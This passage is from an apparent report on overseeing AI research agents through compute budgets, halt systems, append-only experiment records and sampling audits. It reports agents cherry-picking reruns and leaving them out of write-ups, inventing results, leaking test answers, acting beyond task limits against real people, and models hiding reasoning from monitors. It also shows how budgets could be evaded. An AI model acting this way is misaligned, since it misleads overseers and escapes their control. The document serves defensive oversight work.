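where *U* is what finished runs have used, *R* is what the software has reserved for runs in progress, *m* is the new run's maximum and *B* is the budget. If the software ignored *R*, agents could submit all 400 runs in the first minute, while *U* was still zero, and every one would pass.

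When a run ends early, the software returns the unused hours to the budget. If the runs took place one at a time and used 40 GPU-hours each instead of 50, the budget would cover 124 of them. The software would then refuse another 50-hour run because only 40 hours would be left.

Agents could still get past a programme budget by spreading the 400 runs over eight programmes, each of which would use only 2,500 GPU-hours. To catch this, the lab can store with every saved model the total compute that went into it and into the models it came from. If training above 10,000 GPU-hours is a reserved decision, the software would stop the chain at run 201, whichever programme that run belonged to. This check would miss runs that don't build on one another, so the lab should also add up the compute used by each responsible researcher.

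### Expiry and requests for more

Reservations need to expire, because an agent that crashes before its job starts would otherwise tie up the hours indefinitely. A day is probably long enough. The programme's budget should expire when its approval does, with nothing carried over. If ten finished programmes each carried over 1,000 GPU-hours, agents could use 10,000 on work that no one had approved. The Kempner Institute tells its researchers to release processors they aren't using, since an idle model can occupy GPUs that other people need.

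An agent that needs more compute files a top-up request. The request should state how much compute the programme has used, what it has found, and what questions a specific further amount would settle. A person approves or rejects the request through the approval queue. The software can prompt the agent to file the request when 80% of the budget has been used, so that work does not stop while the request is pending.

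Top-ups are easy to approve without much thought. According to the website shtefai, employees who reach a spending cap in OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT can request more credit and describe their project, and an administrator can approve the request with one click. That is reasonable for office software, but a laboratory could double a research programme through five small top-ups without anyone asking whether it should grow that much. Each request should therefore show the original budget and all earlier top-ups, and a programme that has doubled should go back for a full review.

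The largest training runs need closer review than a form allows. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. A laboratory could enforce such a rule by releasing compute in stages and withholding the next stage until a reviewer accepts the documentation.

### How agents used a $3,000 budget

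Agents are not good at managing their own budgets. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 of credit for AI models and separate credit for GPUs. It could check its spending at any time, and the researchers encouraged it to use whatever remained.

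*AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that both agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, spent less than half of the money ($1,130 and $1,235). One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

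When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and could not use the remaining time, about 100 hours. A limit of $500 a day would have prevented that, but it might not have improved the research, because the run had nearly all the other failings of the first two.

Three runs are too few to show how often agents misjudge a budget, but they show that setting only a total budget won't make an agent pace itself. They also show that low spending is not a sign of efficient work. An agent that stops at 40% of its budget may have answered the question or given up, and someone has to read the result to tell which.

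### Detecting misuse

Compute limits do not show what agents do with the compute they are allowed. Clymer and colleagues want companies to be able to detect agents "egregiously misusing compute", for example by starting unauthorised training runs or doing research on weapons of mass destruction. Their four recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

The full recommendation covers large amounts of compute for training, experiments or inference. A company should know, for instance, if a model is using excessive inference to look for ways to undermine safety measures. The suggested tools include monitoring, internal security and compute limits on experiments. These tools must withstand models that try to subvert them, unless the company has strong evidence that its models are trustworthy. The company also needs a plan for restricting agents' access when it detects suspicious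 activity and, if necessary, shutting them down.

Clymer and colleagues want all this in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define that as when giving up agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the company's engineers and researchers. No company is likely to try either, so it will be hard to know when the deadline has passed. A laboratory whose agents already launch most experiments should assume it needs the tools now.

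Comparing two sets of records would catch the crudest cases of unapproved compute use. On a given day, the example lab's launch software might account for 14,000 GPU-hours while counters on the processors record 14,400. The other 400 belong to no approved run, and someone should find out what used them. The cause will usually be mundane, such as a job that kept running after the software had marked it finished. Agents must not be able to edit either set of records. The lab can also look for jobs that don't do what they were declared to do, such as a test that saves a new model.

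An agent that uses an approved run for an unapproved purpose is much harder to detect, because the compute it uses matches the approved total. The lab then depends on people or AI monitors reading what the agent did.

### Stopping work that has already started

A compute cap eventually stops a run even if nobody has noticed a problem. For example, a run on eight GPUs reaches a 50 GPU-hour cap after six and a quarter hours. A halt system lets people stop the run sooner if they notice a problem.

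OpenAI's *Control Room: A new way to track and stop AI workloads* (November 2026) describes a central system connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including output for training and evaluation. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and model output stops if Control Room itself goes down.

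That last choice means a fault in Control Room could interrupt research that nobody was worried about, but the alternative is worse because agents would keep running just when nobody could stop them. A laboratory that builds something similar should also cancel the jobs an agent has already submitted, because training can continue after the agent has stopped. It should freeze the programme's budget as well, so that another agent does not resubmit the work.

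The 35 seconds start only once someone has decided to act. Pistillo and colleagues describe an earlier incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A faster switch would have helped little if people spent most of that time deciding whether to act.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that staff should pause a flagged activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The company also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If OpenAI meets both targets, a run could continue for about an hour after it goes wrong. On 100 GPUs, that is 100 GPU-hours, and the final 35 seconds account for about one of them.

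### Limits for a whole company

The limits described so far determine how much compute agents can spend without asking. Some researchers want governments or the public to know that amount for each AI company. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and what access they have to training runs and model evaluations.

Someone would have to define "discretion", because a person approves each programme's budget at the example lab but agents choose the runs. If four active programmes have each used 2,000 of their 5,000 GPU-hours, agents could still decide how to use the remaining 12,000. The lab should report that figure, because reporting only the 50 GPU-hours allowed for one run would be badly misleading.

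In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies publish a related figure, the ratio of compute for AI-designed experiments to compute for human-designed ones. This ratio reflects how much compute agents used, whereas the measure proposed by Pistillo and colleagues reflects how much they could have used. A company whose agents left large budgets unused would look cautious by the ratio but exposed to risk by the other measure.

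Lifland and colleagues (2026) go beyond measurement and propose capping the compute used for capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. They also propose a waiting period before a model may do AI research, which would give a company time to test the model first. With such a wait, OpenAI might have discovered Astra's possible cyber capabilities before some of the Astra-class experiments began, if it had used the time for testing.

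"Pacing" has become a common name for slowing AI development deliberately. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for it. Fist and colleagues consider the term vague and propose a conditional version:

1. Analysts identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
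2. If a company crosses a threshold, incentives encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research.
3. The resources go either to spreading existing AI more widely, by running models for customers and developing new applications, or to making further automation safer. The second option includes strengthening society's defences.

The proposal would change nothing until a company crossed a threshold. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. The proposal is appealing because people who disagree about how far automation will go can agree on it in advance, since those who expect little automation would also expect the thresholds never to matter. But thresholds take time to negotiate, and Fist and colleagues ask how long policymakers would have if capabilities keep growing exponentially.

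### Cost, competition and verification

Compute budgets add far less overhead than monitoring, because the scheduler already counts GPU-hours. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. At that rate, if the example lab's agents used 5,000 GPU-hours a day for inference, monitoring them would take another 1,000. The main drawback of budgets is that some research has to wait for a top-up. A laboratory can reduce these delays by setting generous limits for harmless work.

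Company-wide caps could have much bigger downsides. Fist and colleagues accept that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new medicines, so they would redirect compute rather than leave it idle. When OpenAI restricted Astra, other work replaced most of the lost processor time within a week, which is some evidence that companies can redirect compute quickly. But OpenAI chose that work itself, and a company left to choose may not pick safety research or work that benefits the public.

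Competition is a stronger objection to company-wide caps than to budgets for agents. A programme budget changes who approves the spending, but the company can still use as much compute as before. A cap on capabilities research can put a careful company behind its rivals, and Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect an early lead to grow into a lasting one. To address this, Fist and colleagues require that no policy systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The company also paused some of its own training in 2026, so competition doesn't rule out every unilateral step. But short pauses after an incident are much easier to accept than a permanent cap, and a lasting cap will probably have to apply to the main competitors too.

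Verification is the hardest of the three problems. Outsiders cannot see a company's scheduler, and even invited assessors may be unable to check how it uses compute. Pistillo and colleagues point out that METR planned to check how much compute Anthropic gave to safety work, but the check was dropped midway through the assessment. Fist and colleagues recommend a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with hardware for testing it, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. They also want US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute without other countries' cooperation. Until such tools work, outsiders have to trust a company's own figures to judge whether it is keeping to a company-wide cap.

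Even if compute were measured better, it would still be unclear what counts as capabilities research. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors was intended as safety research, yet its agents succeeded by making a stronger model perform better. A cap on compute for capabilities research would give every company a reason to classify such work as safety research. Limits on total compute, or on the compute that agents control, avoid this problem because an auditor only has to count the hours of compute and establish who could use them.

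## Keeping a record of every experiment

An auditor can count compute hours only if the laboratory recorded them, and most questions about an experiment need a fuller record. If a result looks wrong six months later, someone who had no part in the work should be able to find out what the agent ran, who allowed it, what it produced, and which later experiments relied on it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems produce extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. A laboratory can also monitor an agent continuously, which human researchers would not accept. But logs are a useful record only if each one is linked to the approval, code and results for the same experiment.

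### What the record contains

| Part | What it includes | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The form as filed, and every earlier version | The agent |
| Approval | The approval the run relied on, who gave it and why | The approval queue |
| Agent | Its model version, its instructions and its permissions at launch | The service that starts agents |
| Code and data | The exact versions of both, and the random starting point | Launch software |
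| Commands | Every command and tool call, with its time and the response | The environment the agent works in |
| Resources | Processor-hours, start and end times, network connections | The scheduler and the network |
| Raw outputs | Every score, error message and saved model, including those from failed attempts | The job |
| Conclusions | What the agent claims, and the output file behind each number | The agent |
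| Later uses | Every run, report or model that draws on the outputs | Launch software, whenever a job opens them |

The agent writes only the declaration and the conclusions. Systems outside its control produce the rest of the record, so a reviewer can use that part to check what the agent wrote.

The record should include the agent's permissions because they change, and a reviewer needs to know what the agent could do when the experiment ran. Chan and colleagues count lists of AI permissions among the easiest things for a company to start tracking. The record should also list later uses of the run's results, the only part that keeps growing after the run ends. If run 188 turns out to be faulty, this list shows which runs built on it.

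This record lets someone repeat the training job but probably not the agent's decisions, because the same model can respond differently to the same instructions and its developer may have retired it. The log of commands may be the only evidence of how the agent reached its result.

### Storage that the agent cannot edit

The laboratory should keep records in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. To correct a mistake, a person or agent adds an entry that refers to the earlier one.

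An agent can damage its own record without bad intentions. It might delete the logs of failed runs while tidying a folder, or overwrite its first results after fixing a bug. An agent that has broken a rule also has a motive to remove the evidence. In either case, the reviewer would see no sign of a problem in the record and have no reason to look further.

Software can make changes to old entries visible by giving each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents:

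*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint and *H* is the function that calculates the fingerprint. If someone alters entry 500 of 2,000, its fingerprint and the 1,500 that follow no longer match. A person with full control of the storage could recalculate them all, so the laboratory should copy the latest fingerprint every day to a system that neither its agents nor their operators can change.

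Research groups have begun to build similar systems. *Symposium* (2026) describes a framework that separates a scientific community's history from the agents that work on it, so the history survives when the community changes models. MoltJournal, an experimental server where agents submit and review papers, puts every submission, review and decision in a public log that anyone can download (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*). Once outsiders hold copies, nobody can change the original unnoticed. A laboratory with confidential data could publish just the fingerprints instead of the full log.

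Permanent storage also preserves passwords and personal data that should not be in the record. In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. Software should remove passwords and personal data before it writes an entry. If it misses a password, the laboratory should cancel that password. The laboratory may also need a procedure for deleting an entry's contents while keeping the entry's fingerprint and the reason for the deletion.

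How long to keep a record depends mostly on its size. Suppose each experiment at the example lab leaves ten megabytes of forms, commands, scores and logs. At 2,000 experiments a day, that is about 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive, so the lab might as well keep it indefinitely. A saved model with a billion parameters takes up about two gigabytes, so keeping one from every experiment would require 200 times as much space. The lab could delete the saved models 90 days after a programme ends, unless later work uses them or someone is investigating the programme.

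### Comparing the declaration with what happened

When a run ends, software can compare the declaration with the record and find differences in compute, data, network connections and duration without understanding the research. Duration is worth checking separately from compute because a job that used 1.7 processor-hours but took nine hours to finish may have stalled or been paused.

The software should allow for small differences. If each of the four comparisons raised a false alarm in 1% of runs, independently of the others, about 79 of the example lab's 2,000 daily runs would need attention, taking up about two thirds of the team's 120 reviews. The lab should set the tolerances from past runs and record differences within them without flagging them for review.

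Differences in purpose and interpretation need judgement, and a person must also judge what many of the differences found by software mean. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues planned 42 hours of exploration to evaluate three methods. It settled on the first after five hours, once a quick test had given some positive results. Software could easily detect the missing 37 hours, but a person would have to decide whether the agent had found a good method early or had stopped looking too soon. Kirgis and colleagues interpreted it as stopping too soon.

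A run can match its declaration and still mislead. In the example lab's fine-tuning programme, suppose run 188 uses all the answers and scores 70%, while run 212 leaves out the most doubtful ones and scores 71%. The agent repeats run 212 seven times, as runs 213 to 219, changing only the random starting point and filing an accurate declaration each time. Run 217 scores 74%, and the agent reports that leaving out doubtful answers raises accuracy from 70% to 74%.

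| Run 217 | Declared | Recorded | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.5 processor-hours, 2 at most | 1.7 | Software: within the limit |
| Duration | About 90 minutes on one processor | 102 minutes | Software: consistent with the compute |
| Data | Model B and dataset 1 | The same files | Software: match |
| Network | No connections | One blocked attempt, by a program looking for updates | Software finds it; a person decides once that such attempts are harmless |
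| Result | 71–75% | 74% | Software: inside the range |
| Purpose | To see how much run 212's result varies | The agent used the repeats to pick the best score | Needs judgement |
| Interpretation | None yet | "Accuracy rises from 70% to 74%" | Needs judgement |

The eight runs averaged 71.5% (71, 72, 70, 71, 72, 74, 71 and 71%), so the improvement is about 1.5 points rather than 4. Even that could be chance, because repeats vary by about a point and the agent ran the comparison only once.

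Repeating the run was good practice, and the agent would have deserved credit for reporting all eight scores. Software can help catch the omission by listing every run that used the same code, data and settings as the reported one. A reviewer who sees seven unreported repeats can ask for the average score in a minute or two.

### How reliable agents' write-ups are

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, working as agents, to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method designed by people.

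Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

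A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. Astra's write-up did not mention the method, although the model had searched the starting code for the method's name. Owen and Bye observe that the first two models' write-ups misled mainly by omission and were not directly untrue. They leave open whether the models cheated deliberately, were confused or behaved incoherently. A laboratory can discount the result without settling that question, but it needs a record of the runs that the agent left out.

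Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents also supplied a single script to reproduce all their results. In five cases, a subordinate agent misreported or invented a result, but the coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five.

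The original researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. One agent had tested a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in its data, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The experiments and numbers were real, so comparing them with the record would not have exposed the mistake.

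### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

The largest test of such records so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv and released in November 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks. The agents produced 936 studies and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files behind them.

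Agents that audited the studies recalculated the main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the agents running the studies rarely invented or miscopied their main figures. The audit does not show how many errors the ledger prevented, because no comparison group worked without one.

A ledger cannot reveal a fault in the code that produced the file. The agents also founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code of three pending submissions. In each, the editor found a serious mismatch between what the code did and what the paper claimed. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. In all three cases, a reported number can still match its output file. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own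 submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The ledger could not prevent misinterpretation either. Of 552 summaries that reported a null result, 68% treated it as proof that no effect existed. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The messages were real outputs but were irrelevant to the question.

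AI reviewers who read only the text were a poor remedy. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those openly disclosed the limitation. A guest editor learned more by turning 276 criticisms into scripts and running them on the saved data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. A laboratory should therefore store its data and runnable code, because reviewers can't do this kind of check from a description of the method.

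### What records miss

Even a perfect record may be too long to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a project in which Anthropic's Claude, coordinating about 60 other agents, wrote roughly 31 million tokens while proving a result about the Riemann zeta function. The example lab's whole team would need about 52 days to read them. Most of the record is for reference, so the lab should make it easy to search. Software can take just seconds to find every run that loaded a faulty dataset, while people concentrate on reading a sample.

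Some activity never enters the record. METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in a test of hacking skills had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, and before resuming them it tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

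Comparing the scheduler's list of jobs with the stored records would reveal some missing records, but it would not detect work done outside the laboratory's own machines. During a test that an error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service, which AISI discovered through a security alert. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts its monitor detects as a minimum, and a laboratory should treat its own count of undeclared activity the same way.

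The agent's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, is becoming a less reliable part of the record. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch unwanted behaviour in AISI's tests of new models. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

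One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it in ordinary work.

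Models' visible reasoning will probably become less useful for monitoring them as they improve, as Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models get better at reasoning without writing it out as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

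Laboratories should still keep a record of what the agents write. In Epoch AI's test, the models' own words showed awareness that the reruns would inflate their scores, which a list of jobs could not have shown. Reviewers should treat this record like the unverified fields of a declaration, as a possible reason to increase scrutiny but never to reduce it.

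## Auditing a sample of the experiments

The example lab's agents run 10,000 experiments in a five-day week, and the lab keeps a record of each one. After approvals and reserved decisions, its reviewers have 25 hours a week for finished work, enough to read 100 records at 15 minutes each. In a sampling audit, auditors thoroughly check a selected part of the experiments and use what they find to draw conclusions about all of them.

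The lab first has to decide what counts as a fault. Breaking a programme's terms clearly counts, but Chan and colleagues warn that reasonable people disagree about defects in scientific work. In this section, a fault is anything that would have led a careful reviewer to stop the run or reject its result.

### How many audits it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fraction *f* of the experiments are faulty. An experiment picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* experiments picked at random are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability *p* of finding at least one fault is therefore:

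*p* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Moving the power to one side gives (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of audits:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

If 5% of experiments are faulty, the lab needs to audit a random sample of 45 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one faulty experiment (*n* = ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = −2.303 / −0.0513 ≈ 44.9, rounded up).

| Share faulty | 50% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance | 99% chance |
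|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Bodkin and colleagues, whose audits question researchers about their own projects, publish the same figures for failure rates of 5% (14, 45 and 90), 10% and 25%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses the same formula to decide how many repeat runs must pass without an outcome before that outcome counts as rare. Its figures for 99% confidence are 44, 90, 228 and 459.

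A small sample is enough to find common faults. If a quarter of the experiments are faulty, an auditor who reads 17 of them will almost certainly find at least one faulty experiment. Each time the fault rate halves, the sample needed for the same level of certainty roughly doubles.

To estimate a fault rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the lab would need about 750 audits, compared with 149 to find a single fault. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the standard formulas for both tasks. Veterinarians have worked on these problems for decades because they often have to judge a whole herd from a few animals.

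### What a clean sample shows

Auditors who find nothing will want to know how many faults they could have missed. With 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time, so (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small. This gives the "rule of three":

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 audits find no faults, the share of experiments with faults is probably below 1%. If 100 audits find none, it is probably below 3%, so the example lab could still have up to 300 faulty experiments a week.

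A very small sample can rule out very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) had agents repeat office tasks and counted how often they did damage. On one task, they did damage in 4 of 32 repeats, although all 32 were recorded as passes. An auditor who checked only one of these repeats would have had a seven in eight chance of seeing no damage. On many other tasks, agents did no damage in eight repeats, but the 95% interval for the true rate of damage on each of these tasks still extended to 37%.

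A sample cannot prove that the experiments have no faults at all. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that, for animal disease, such proof would require testing every individual with a perfect test.

### Ten faulty experiments in 10,000

Suppose ten of the example lab's 10,000 weekly experiments are faulty, so *f* is 0.1%. A random sample of 100 will include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, so the auditors would find nothing in about nine weeks out of ten.

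For a 95% chance, the formula gives 2,995 audits. This is slightly too many because the formula assumes an endless supply of experiments, whereas each audit at the lab leaves one fewer to check. If auditors read *n* of *N* experiments, they miss a given faulty one with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and miss all ten with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)¹⁰. Setting that to 5% gives a corrected figure of about 2,590 audits. The correction matters here because the sample is over a quarter of the total, but it makes almost no difference for a sample of 100.

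Auditors also miss faults. If they recognise a share *s* of the faults they read, *f* in the formula becomes *sf*:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *sf*)

European authorities use this calculation when they look for a tapeworm in wild animals. *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* checks one country's plan to detect an infection rate of 1% with 95% confidence, using a test that detects 78% of infections. The plan required 383 samples, the number the formula gives, and 393 if the test detected only 76%.

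| Assumptions | Audits for a 95% chance | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Endless supply, perfect auditors | 2,995 | 749 |
| 10,000 experiments, perfect auditors | about 2,590 | 647 |
| Endless supply, auditors spot 70% of faults | 4,279 | 1,070 |
| 10,000 experiments, auditors spot 70% of faults | about 3,700 | 925 |

The team has 150 hours a week for all its reviewing, so none of these is possible.

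Reading more records less carefully may not help, because a quick check can miss errors that a careful one would catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this trade-off on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs containing planted errors. The reviewer caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and the result may not apply to people.

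If these rates held at the example lab, the best number of lookups per record would depend on how long auditors need to understand a record first. Suppose that takes six minutes and each lookup takes one. In 25 hours, auditors could read 100 records with nine lookups each, or 214 records with one. The 214 quick audits would find about as many faults as 69 thorough ones, so the 100 thorough audits would find more. If understanding a record took no time, quick audits would find far more faults than thorough ones in the same hours, because the first lookup catches more than any later one.

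### Choosing which experiments to audit

In a simple random sample, every experiment has the same chance of selection. This suits a laboratory that knows little about where its faults are. The auditors need a complete list of experiments to choose from, which the scheduler can supply. The tapeworm survey relied on samples that hunters volunteered, with a focus on the south of the country, but an automated laboratory can sample from all its experiments.

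A simple random sample can miss a small group. The example lab approves 200 experiments a week individually because they carry more risk, and a random sample of 100 from that week's 10,000 would include none of them 13% of the time. A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the experiments into groups and drawing at random from each. It works best when fault rates differ between groups and are similar within them. To estimate the overall fault rate, the lab has to weight each group's rate by its share of all experiments.

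Auditors can also give riskier experiments a higher chance of selection. This finds more faults, but it makes the laboratory look worse than it is unless they correct for it. The Horvitz–Thompson correction counts each fault found as 1/*π* faults, where *π* is the experiment's chance of selection. Suppose auditors check 5% of 1,000 high-risk runs and find five faults, then check 0.5% of 9,000 other runs and find one. The high-risk faults count as 20 each and the other as 200, for an estimated total of 300 faulty runs, or 3%. Dividing the six faults by the 95 audits would give 6.3%.

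The US tax authority, the IRS, has to both catch underpayment and measure it. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and separately selects suspicious returns to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used past audits to test whether one sample could do both jobs:

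| How the simulation picked 600 returns a year | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Highest predicted, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| By weighted chance, with the correction | $41.5 million | 0.4% |

The last method looks best, but its estimates varied about twice as much from one trial to the next as those from a purely random sample. In a laboratory that audits 100 runs a week, such estimates would be very erratic, because one fault in a low-risk run can count as 200 faults. The laboratory would do better to measure the rate with a separate random sample.

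Sequential designs use each finding to decide what to audit next. In the basic method of Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, an AI system gives each of its decisions a confidence score between 0 and 1. Auditors check every decision below a threshold and spot-check a random share of the rest. Each error they find moves the threshold by

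*η*(1 − *π* − *α*)/*π*

where *π* is the chance that the decision had of an audit, *α* is the share of errors that the laboratory will let escape, and *η* sets the size of the steps. Suppose *α* is 10%, the spot checks cover 1% and *η* is 0.001. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.089, so many more decisions get an audit. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.0001.

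Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping stays within (1/*η* + 1/*γ*)/*m* of the target, where *γ* is the spot-check rate and *m* is the expected number of errors so far. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the confidence scores, but it does assume that auditors never miss an error. With the settings above, the bound is 1,100/*m*. It falls to ten percentage points after 11,000 expected errors, which takes 21 years at ten a week. Auditing in batches loosens the bound further. The method suits frequent, minor errors. In its two safety tests, 21% and 30% of the items were errors.

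In acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, an inspector checks a fixed number of items and rejects the whole batch if more than a set number are defective. Reviewers could treat a research programme as a batch and use the audits to decide whether other teams may use its results. By the formula, reviewers who audit 59 runs and allow no faults would reject a programme with 5% faulty runs 95% of the time, but they would also reject a programme with only 1% faulty runs 45% of the time. If they audited 93 runs and allowed one fault, they would reject the first programme just as often but the second only 24% of the time. This many audits are worth the time only for results that a lot of later work will rely on.

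Financial auditors often choose random dollars instead of random invoices, so that large invoices are more likely to be chosen, and they may check every item above a certain size. A laboratory could choose random processor-hours in the same way. A run that used 50 processor-hours would be 25 times as likely to be chosen as a run that used two. This method suits cases where larger runs can do more harm, but it should not be the only one, because a small run can also be dangerous.

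### A weekly plan for the example lab

The lab runs 20 programmes of 490 experiments in a week, as well as the 200 individually approved experiments. It could divide its 100 audits like this:

| Audits | Which experiments | How the lab chooses them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Three from each programme | At random, one each from the early, middle and late runs | Estimate the fault rate and notice drift |
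| 10 | Individually approved experiments | At random | Check whether runs kept to what reviewers approved |
| 25 | Runs that look risky | Flags from AI monitors, mismatches with the declaration, surprising results, new model versions | Find faults |
| 5 | Runs that another auditor has passed | At random, without telling the second auditor | Estimate how many faults auditors miss |

Each day, software should draw the random sample from finished runs, using random numbers that agents cannot see or influence. Auditors must finish auditing every run in the sample, even if it looks dull. Bodkin and colleagues have the same rule for their random picks, and report them separately from those chosen for risk. If an auditor cannot judge a run because part of the record is missing, the run should go on hold.

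The 25 risky picks are the lab's best chance of finding rare faults. Suppose the lab's monitors and rules flag 200 runs a week, including five of that week's ten faulty runs. Reading 25 of the 200 at random would catch at least one fault in 49% of weeks, compared with 6% for the 60 random audits. But if the flags were no better than chance, the 25 picks would find a fault in only about one week in 40. The random audits help the lab notice this because they include runs that nothing flagged.

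One clean week of random audits shows only that fewer than about 5% of programme runs are faulty. After 12 clean weeks, the lab would have 720 audits and could conclude that the rate is below 0.4%, or below 0.6% if auditors spot 70% of faults. This assumes the agents have not changed much over those weeks, so the count starts again with each new model version.

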